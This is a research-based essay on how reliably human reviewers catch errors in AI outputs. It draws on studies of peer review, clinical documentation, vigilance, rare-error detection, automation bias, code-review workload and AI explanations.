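Journal peer reviewers usually know the field, but they read a manuscript and don't see the laboratory, the patients or, in most cases, the raw data.

In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on two of the eight on average. Requiring reviewers to sign their reports, which makes them easier to hold to account, did not significantly change this number, and neither did hiding the authors' names.

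*What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The researchers prepared three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors, or 29% to 33%, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Schroter and colleagues concluded that editors should not assume that reviewers will detect most major errors.

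The trial, described in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), tested whether training helps reviewers. Some attended a workshop, others received a self-teaching package, and a control group got neither. Training had only a slight effect on how many errors they found. Cochrane's review of ten studies also concludes that training may slightly improve error detection. Short courses evidently don't close a gap of this size.

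Reviewers may have noticed more errors than these catch rates show. A reviewer who finds that the authors assigned patients to treatments in a biased way has enough reason to recommend rejection, and may not list the other eight errors. The aircraft inspectors who reported the broken frame but not the crack above it may have done something similar. However, the rates probably overstate the share of errors that peer review catches overall. Researchers can plant only errors that a manuscript can reveal, so these trials leave out mistakes that nobody could find without the data.

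### Where review removed errors

Doctors did much better in a study at a large hospital in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency physicians write discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, the physicians edited AI drafts for the same cases, presented in random order. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

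The researchers found that one of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed this error, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. Conditions for catching it were unusually good, because each physician had already written up the same patient that day and had the facts fresh in mind. With only one error and six reviewers, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 36% to over 99%.

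The drafts also contained six omissions. The researchers checked the physicians' handwritten notes for the omitted items and found them missing from 21 of 36 notes (58%). Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the items were unimportant. They may be right, but the same figure would appear if the doctors and the model overlooked the same important items. The audit checked whether the physicians removed the invention from the drafts, but not whether they added the missing items.

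Editing also slightly lowered the notes' ratings for correctness (from 4.45 to 4.38 out of 5) and completeness, as judged by three other emergency physicians who did not know which note was which. The edited notes were more concise, so the physicians who edited them may have cut some useful details along with the clutter. When the researchers counted only the raters' first look at each case, the differences in correctness and completeness were no longer significant.

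O'Kane and colleagues write that human review reduced clinically significant errors in computer-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The numbers come from Zhou and colleagues, who studied 217 notes dictated in 2016 at two American health care organisations. They are shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error, not shares of errors. A professional transcriptionist first corrected the software's text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it.

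| | Software's text | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |
| Clinically significant errors, all notes | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Errors of any kind, all notes | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |

Transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and doctors then cut the rest by about half. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who received only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed. But the transcriptionists also had an advantage, since they worked from the recording and correcting text was their whole job. The doctors often relied on memory after a delay, and half of them signed more than 23 hours after the text came back.

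Some doctors seem to have barely read the notes they signed. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with a conspicuous blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still had these blanks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. The doctors left them unfilled even though the transcriptionist had already done the hardest part of catching an omission, which is finding where it is.

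Dropped and added words were more likely to survive review than other errors. Between the transcriptionist's version and the signed one, dropped words fell by 24% and added words by 18%, while all other errors, mostly wrong words, fell by 39%. Most of these errors were trivial. The pattern makes sense, because a wrong word often looks odd on the page, while a sentence that has lost or gained a "no" still reads well.

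Even people whose only task is to find errors miss some. Zhou and colleagues gave two annotators the accurate transcripts and had them independently mark errors in a subset of 33 notes. Each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, though most of the missed errors were minor.

The software in this study is old and got more than 7% of words wrong. O'Kane and colleagues report 3.7% for an experimental system that adds a language model to speech recognition, tested on dictated orthodontic records. Newer tools also write the note themselves, in fluent prose, rather than only transcribing. A doctor reviewing one of these notes will see fewer errors like the cereal, and a larger proportion of the errors will be ones she can detect only by checking the source. She could therefore catch a smaller share of errors even as the notes improve, so the 2016 figures should not be used to predict her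 catch rate.

### Outputs beyond the reviewer's competence

A hospital that lacks the right expert can usually find one, but for some AI outputs, only a few people in the world may be able to check the work, and they may not have time. For example, an AI model might produce a manuscript with a long proof in a specialised area of mathematics. If the manuscript also gives the proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a program can do part of the checking.

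A Lean proof spells out an argument in enough detail for a program to check. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from results it has already checked. A mathematician who trusts the program does not need to follow the argument to know that it is valid. She can also have Lean list the assumptions the proof rests on, in case one of them is something nobody has proved.

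The reviewer still has to check whether the theorem in Lean is the theorem in the manuscript. Suppose a manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. If the Lean version describes a smaller region by mistake, Lean will accept a correct proof of the weaker result. To find the discrepancy, she must compare the two statements and understand the definitions in them. This takes mathematical training, but much less than following a long research-level proof. She also needs to know the literature to tell whether the result is new, which Lean doesn't check.

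Most work that organisations ask people to review cannot be fully expressed as rules that a program could check. A program can compare the dose in a draft reply with the patient's medication list, but it is much harder to write a rule for when the reply should have advised taking a child to hospital.

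## Attention, workload and rare errors

A reviewer who knows the subject and has the record open can still miss errors. She may have been checking for too long (the vigilance decrement). Errors may be so rare that she misses a larger share of them (the prevalence effect). Or the system may have been right so often that she checks it less (complacency). A manager needs to know which of these is happening, because a break can restore a tired reviewer but doesn't make errors more common.

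### Watching for too long

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long radar operators could watch a screen before starting to miss things. In his test, a pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one each second, and at irregular intervals it jumped twice the usual distance. Participants watched for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter or more in each half hour after that.

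See and colleagues cite a 2002 guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that recommends limiting continuous visual inspection to two hours. Mackworth's results suggest that this limit is too long, since most of the decline in performance had already happened by the second half hour.

The clock test models some kinds of AI oversight better than others. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that quickly disappear, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A draft reply stays on the screen too, so a doctor whose mind wanders can reread it if she notices the lapse. Someone watching an AI agent act in real time may not get a second look. See and colleagues also warn that automation can turn active inspection into passive supervision, which may make vigilance effects worse.

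Some of the decline may come from what reviewers expect at the start. *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) describes experiments from the 1960s in which Colquhoun and Baddeley found that the decline was partly an artefact, because participants began by expecting far more signals than there were. A hospital could create the same problem by training reviewers on drafts full of errors. Their catch rate in the first week would then be a poor guide to the rest of the year.

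### Looking for what is seldom there

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the researchers cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%.

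Douglas Harris had found something similar in industrial inspection in 1968. He gave each of four groups of inspectors work with a different defect rate, and they caught a smaller share of the defects as defects became rarer. Baker and Schuck reanalysed his data in 1975, found no significant difference in d′ between the groups, and concluded that Harris was wrong. Embrey argues that both were right in their own terms. The inspectors could apparently tell good items from bad equally well at every defect rate, but they were less ready to reject items when defects were rare, so a larger share of the defects would still reach customers.

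Later research mostly supports this reading. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In most of them, targets appeared in about half of the trials in one condition and in 2% to 5% in the other. Rarity made people demand much more evidence before deciding that a target was present, but it had no consistent effect on sensitivity. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because there were signs of publication bias and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

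When errors become rarer, a reviewer can sensibly raise her threshold for rejecting a draft. If the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the number of correct drafts for each wrong one rises from 19 to 199. Under the cost rule for inspectors, she should then demand about ten times as much evidence before rejecting a draft, and telling her to concentrate harder doesn't change that.

The effect also appears in clinical work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in that session, where half the cases were positive.

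Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. A reviewer who approves some drafts without taking them in will reject fewer drafts, both bad and good, which looks like a higher threshold for rejection. But such lapses should also lower her measured sensitivity. The pooled studies show no consistent drop, so mind wandering is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

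The proportion of errors a reviewer catches seems to depend on the share of items that are wrong rather than the number of errors she meets in an hour. Embrey cites a 1961 experiment by Colquhoun that supports this for vigilance tasks. If a reviewer handles twice as many drafts per hour at half the error rate, she meets as many errors as before but may catch fewer of them. The evidence from factories is mixed. When Fox and Haslegrave had inspectors check stationary screws, the catch rate rose steadily with the defect rate. When the screws moved past on a conveyor, the defect rate made no significant difference, possibly because the speed of the belt mattered more.

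A particular kind of error can also be rare even when errors are common. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some rare items may have been harder to recognise. Still, a doctor who regularly corrects the tone of AI drafts could easily miss the one draft a year that overlooks a blood clot.

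Laboratory figures may overstate the prevalence effect in offices. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and reviewers of AI outputs seldom get such feedback. In some categorisation tasks without feedback, people even move the other way and start to count more borderline cases as members of the rare category. A reviewer who sees few real errors might start to treat awkward phrasing as one. (Organisations can also make errors less rare for the reviewer by seeding known ones among the outputs.)

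### Relying on a system that is usually right

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested for complacency in 1993 with a flight simulation. Participants handled tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to step in when it missed a malfunction. The system detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than those whose system varied.

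Participants detected the failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency therefore seems to depend on what else people have to do. Someone with three tasks will give less attention to the one that seems to be running well on its own. This is a reasonable use of limited attention until the automation fails. A doctor who approves drafts between appointments is in this position.

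Complacency and the prevalence effect are easy to confuse because both can arise when a model rarely makes errors. A complacent reviewer checks less, while a reviewer with a higher threshold may check just as carefully but need more evidence before flagging an error. If a hospital gave its doctors a quiet hour to check drafts, complacency should decline, but the threshold might not change.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job they can, and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But the operator loses practice when she no longer does the job by hand, and the cases she has to take over tend to be unusual ones that need more skill than the routine work did.

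A doctor who only edits drafts could lose practice at deciding what a reply should contain, and she needs that skill to notice an omission. A new doctor might never learn it. The doctors at the Dutch hospital still wrote many replies from scratch, so they kept some practice. Bainbridge's paper is an argument about industrial operators and doesn't give a rate at which skill fades, so a hospital can't use it to decide how many replies a doctor should write unaided.

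### When the model improves

Reviewers may therefore become less effective as the model improves. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% and the catch rate, which the earlier 1,000-item example held fixed, falls from 85% to 60%. Both catch rates and the review time of two minutes per output are assumptions.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 5 |
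| Catch rate | 85% | 60% |
| Errors that review removes | 42.5 | 3 |
| Errors that escape | 7.5 | 2 |
| Review time per error removed | 47 minutes | 11 hours |

The whole system has improved, with almost three-quarters fewer errors escaping, but review now removes only 3 errors per 1,000 outputs, down from 42.5. Without review, the newer model would let through 5 errors, still fewer than the older model with a good reviewer. If reviewers still caught 85% of errors, only 0.75 would escape, so the decline in reviewing lets through an extra 1.25. Spending 11 hours of work to remove one error may be reasonable for a dangerous dose but absurd for a misspelt street name.

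Assuming a catch rate of 60% is not especially pessimistic. If a reviewer starts with the Sandia inspectors' rates and changes only her threshold for flagging errors, raising it until she catches 60% of them, her false alarm rate falls from 35% to 12%. If her original threshold minimized the total loss from misses and false alarms at an error rate of 5%, the threshold that does so at 0.5% is much higher. At that threshold, she would catch only about 27% of errors, with a false alarm rate of 2%.

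With the newer model, a reviewer who checks 40 drafts a day sees a wrong one about once every five working days and catches one about once every eight. She could go a whole week without any sign that her reviewing is useful.

These figures are rates, and a cheaper or faster model may also produce more outputs. If the organisation handles four times as many in the same period, 8 errors escape, compared with 7.5 before, and someone has to find time to review the additional 3,000 outputs.

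### Minutes per item

A manager can work out how much time reviewers have on average with simple arithmetic:

minutes per item = number of reviewers × review minutes per reviewer ÷ number of items

Six reviewers who each spend five hours a day on review have 1,800 minutes between them. If 600 items arrive each day, they can spend three minutes on each. If the number of items triples to 1,800 and the organisation adds three reviewers, the time per item falls to a minute and a half.

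Visual search theory gives a rough idea of what this does to the catch rate. Suppose that the reviewer searches at random, so that she is equally likely to come across the error at any moment. The chance that she has found it after t minutes is then:

chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the average time she would need to find an error if she kept looking. If τ is 90 seconds, she finds 63% of errors in 90 seconds and 86% in three minutes. This is only an approximation, because people read text in a more orderly way than the formula assumes. But Embrey cites research in which a random model fitted even well-practised searchers better than a systematic one.

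Experiments on real products support this. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* describes seven studies in which the trade-off between speed and accuracy was similar whatever the product. Embrey cites a 1964 study by Sury in which people could perform worse when the pace was set for them, even if it matched the speed they had worked at unpaced. An hourly quota for reviewers might therefore do harm even if it looks achievable on average.

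The same arithmetic shows how many reviewers an organisation needs. At three minutes each, 1,800 items a day take 5,400 minutes, which is a day's work for 18 reviewers. With only nine, the organisation can review half the items properly, spend 90 seconds on each item, or let the queue grow by 900 items a day. A growing queue soon becomes impossible to hide, so the organisation is under pressure to choose one of the first two options.

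### Twice as much code

Something close to this happened at a mid-sized software company, where programmers submit each code change as a pull request, which colleagues can examine, comment on and approve before it is merged into the main code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*.

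By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. (This figure covers the 564 developers with at least three active months.) Total volume grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

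Because volume grew so much, people still reviewed more changes in total than before. If the 89% also describes the early 2025 baseline, the number of changes with a human review rose about 2.4-fold and the number without one about ninefold.

He et al. call the merge rate "essentially flat", although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality, because a more lenient review process will merge more bad changes. The rate of reversals is better evidence, but programmers may fix a defect without reversing the change that caused it, or not discover it for months. The results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't show that human reviewers still catch the same share of errors, since the AI reviewers may have caught some of what people missed.

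Silent approvals don't prove that reviewers stopped reading, because a reviewer who checks a change carefully and finds nothing wrong has no particular reason to comment. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. They were also no less likely to receive a human review.

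Some changes may be too large for anyone to review properly. In IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy*, Saoud Khalifah, who runs a company that sells AI verification, says that AI agents tend to change thousands of lines at once, which would take a person weeks to review. A median of 61 lines suggests such changes were not typical at this company, though even a few could take up most of a reviewer's month.

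The company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target for output, so other organisations may see a smaller shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. The human review rate for pull requests with no sign of AI use stayed at about 80%. The rate for those with traces of AI use was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. This suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for much of it.

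### Notes that nobody edited

Code review logs at least record whether a person approved the change, while hospitals often have only a count of edits. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, in which 31 physicians used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The physicians produced 7,545 notes this way, but the vendor could supply editing figures for only 960. Physicians had left 143 of those (14.9%) unedited.

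The physicians may still have read those 143 notes. They also assessed the quality of 356 drafts and raised no concerns about 68% of them, so a physician who read every draft closely and corrected only what was wrong might leave far more than 14.9% unedited.

The amount of editing is a poor guide to the number of errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists found nothing wrong with any of the 26 drafts they assessed, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 of their notes with editing figures. They may have had strong views about how a note should read. Across the pilot, physicians' individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

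In the assessed sample, 5.3% of drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, about eight of the 143 unedited notes would contain such an error. If the physicians left those notes alone because they had read them and found them correct, there might be none. The editing figures fit both possibilities, and finding out which is true would require comparing the unedited notes with the recorded consultations.

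Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of unedited notes over time to detect changes in how carefully physicians review. A rise could also mean the software has improved, so a hospital that sees one should check a sample of those notes before it blames the physicians.

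## How the AI's answer influences the reviewer

An AI's answer can mislead a reviewer even when she has enough time, the right knowledge and the record open. Suppose a parent writes that a child is vomiting and has stomach pain. A doctor who starts from a blank reply has to think of possible causes. If a draft already blames a stomach bug, she only has to decide whether the draft is wrong, and she may never think of another cause. Vomiting fits a stomach bug, but it also fits diabetic ketoacidosis, which 15 of the 20 doctors in Biro and colleagues' test missed when they reviewed a draft about a stomach bug.

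Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Unlike complacency, it can affect a reviewer who examines the case closely, because she may interpret what she sees as support for the AI's answer.

Following the AI is sometimes reasonable. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, she would make fewer mistakes by accepting all of the AI's answers than by relying on her own judgment. But she would then catch no errors, and the organisation would get the same outputs without her.

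A reviewer can accept a false statement that she could have caught by checking it. She can also miss a problem that the AI did not mention, in which case the output contains no statement about it for her to check.

### Following a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

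| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Only five readers were in the very experienced group.

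The table doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. If the inexperienced readers would have been right half the time on their own, the correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the wrong ones lowered it by about as much.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that the AI's error rate was far higher than in clinical use. The high error rate could make the result look too bad or too good. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion in almost a third of cases have more chance to become suspicious than those who see one in a hundred. The experiment is best treated as a historical benchmark for how far a suggestion can sway a trained reader, not as an estimate for any current tool.

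The more recent *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations in which doctors saw an AI's suggested diagnoses with consultations in which they didn't. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients played by a language model, while a separate AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors saw the suggestions in 140 randomly chosen consultations. In the other 120, the assistant produced suggestions without showing them, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer.

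| | Doctor saw the suggestion | Doctor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: doctor's first diagnosis matched it | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| AI right: doctor's first diagnosis matched it | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

The second column shows that doctors often made the same mistakes without seeing a suggestion, so the AI can't be blamed for all 29 matching mistakes. The cases were deliberately difficult. Seeing a suggestion raised agreement with it by 16 points when it was wrong and by 18 points when it was right, so there is little sign that the doctors could tell good suggestions from bad ones. The effect of the wrong suggestions is uncertain, though. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, it was 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37.

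The assistant still helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 75% of the consultations with visible suggestions and 65% of those without. (The doctors without suggestions had no reference materials either, and one of the study's listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant.) A general formula explains how an AI can improve average results even if reviewers follow its mistakes:

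change in accuracy = (1 − error rate) × gain when the AI is right − error rate × loss when the AI is wrong

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much doctors gain from seeing a right suggestion and lose from seeing a wrong one. Doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 79 of 140 consultations when they saw the AI's suggestions, and in 61 of 120 when they didn't. This estimate assumes that the AI was also right in 73 of those 79 consultations and 47 of those 61. When the AI was right, doctors were then correct in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) if they saw its answer and 47 of 73 (64%) if they didn't, a gain of about 18 points. When the AI was wrong, they were correct in 6 of 51 (12%) if they saw its answer and 14 of 47 (30%) if they didn't, a loss of about 18 points. When the gain and loss are equal, an AI raises average accuracy as long as it is right more than half the time,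 even if doctors catch few of its mistakes.

A more accurate AI can help reviewers correct many more mistakes than it causes. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the help of an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). In 477, the pathologists reached a correct diagnosis after getting it wrong unaided. Even if the model had misled them all 120 times, the corrections would outnumber the new mistakes by about four to one. But results like these come mostly from the AI's accuracy, and don't show that the pathologists would catch its errors.

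### Overlooking what the AI did not flag

Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking data reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* may explain the drop. Readers looked at these cases less often and more briefly when the AI had marked nothing.

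In the terms used for factory inspection, a wrong suggestion from the AI can cause a decision error, where the reviewer misjudges something they have seen, while a missing mark can cause a search error, where they overlook something. Telling reviewers to be sceptical of the AI's marks won't help them much to find a cancer the AI didn't mark.

The experiment was small, and the researchers chose a set with unusually many AI errors. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez also covers, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. It also cut the reading workload by 44%. An AI can therefore help readers find more cancers overall, even if it makes them worse at finding the ones it misses.

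Designers might try to prevent bad advice by hiding the outputs that the AI is least sure about. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but made people miss more problems (false negatives), possibly because they took the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

### Experts at their own work

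Some studies find little or no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found it with four that didn't. Their list of nine includes one study twice, so the counts are approximate. Many of the studies that found automation bias tested paid online workers on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When domain experts did tasks that matched their real work, three studies found much weaker bias and four found none.

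There is good reason not to apply figures from online workers to doctors. Comparing studies of the two groups can't isolate the cause of any difference, because the studies also differed in how hard the tasks were and how often the AI was wrong. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were strongly affected by the AI's answers while doing a familiar kind of reading, although no patient depended on the result.

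*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives clearer evidence that experience can protect a reader from the AI's errors, because its nine readers saw each of 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. With so few readers, one unusually stubborn expert could affect the result. If the protection comes from practice at the particular task, a senior doctor may lose it when reviewing outputs outside her specialty.

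### When research makes a wrong answer more convincing

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who expects the AI to be right can therefore spend a long time checking its answer and end up more confident in a mistake.

In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated which answer was correct, then read GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The researchers had told them that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

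After researching the questions, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. They answered 73% to 74% of the questions correctly, but would have got 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer without checking it. The research took each person about 16 hours, at 20 minutes a question.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing an AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers holds capable people back, but the result is a reason to test whether it does.

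One of the Lojban questions shows how checking can mislead. Its two answer options were translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed in a single word. Half of the participants also received AI-written suggestions for what to check, including whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both translations began with those words, so checking them could not help anyone choose between the two. Someone who found that GPT-4 had explained the words correctly might still trust its answer more. Overall, the suggested checks did not improve accuracy.

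Better arguments can make this worse. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Khan and colleagues (2024), in which AI advisers argued for the right answer only half the time. The people judging the advisers agreed more often with stronger ones and became less accurate. In ordinary use a stronger model would also be right more often, so the result shows the effect of persuasiveness alone. Researchers found in 2024 that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. Recchia and colleagues did no such training, but they agree that it would create a more challenging baseline for comparing oversight methods.

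### Judging before seeing the answer

If a proposed answer narrows what a reviewer considers, one remedy is to have her reach her own conclusion before seeing it. Ziadeh and Knoche cite one study in which people relied on an AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming a hypothesis. They cite three studies to support the view that forming a hypothesis first can lead to more appropriate reliance and more accurate decisions.

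Judging first is far from a complete remedy. Recchia and colleagues' participants all did so, as did the teachers in Dong and colleagues' experiment, who disagreed with only 44% of the planted errors. Recchia and colleagues' participants may have known too little for a first judgement to help. In an earlier experiment with similar questions, people's first guesses were right 55% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. A doctor who has already concluded that a child needs to go to hospital has a much better reason to resist a draft that attributes the child's illness to a stomach bug.

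Judging first can also weaken the influence of good advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early, but helped little once doctors had formed a hypothesis. The order may matter less with some newer systems. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis as both a first and a second opinion.

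An organisation that wants the best average result from an accurate AI may prefer to show reviewers the AI's answer early, while one that relies on reviewers to catch the AI's errors has more reason to show it late. Judging the case before seeing the answer takes reviewers more time, because they do part of the work the AI was supposed to save. A hospital could limit the extra time by asking for one short judgement before the AI's draft appears, such as whether the patient needs urgent care.

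### Explanations

An explanation could expose a bad answer by revealing a faulty step, or it could make the answer more persuasive. Spitzer and colleagues tested three formats for AI answers with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

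| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct, and for the list they refer to the top diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation.

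The higher accuracy seems to have other causes. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it didn't, and radiologists followed its right answers somewhat more often when they came with reasoning. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. Each format had only a handful of wrong diagnoses among its 20 cases, so the rates at which radiologists followed wrong diagnoses are rough.

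The list of five possible diagnoses did worst at preventing mistakes, although doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list may give the impression that nothing is missing. A reviewer can choose from it without looking for other diagnoses.

Other studies of explanations are also discouraging. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice. It cites another by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations often contained errors. Sánchez adds that an explanation written after the fact may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In that case, a reviewer can find every step plausible but learn little about whether the answer is right.

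Explanations are most likely to help when checking them is easier than doing the task. If an AI marks a spot on an image, a radiologist can look at that spot. If a draft gives a dose and quotes the line of the medication list it came from, a doctor can compare the two in seconds. But if a draft explains why a patient's chest pain is muscular, the doctor has to consider the symptoms, the history and the other possible causes to check it, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis.

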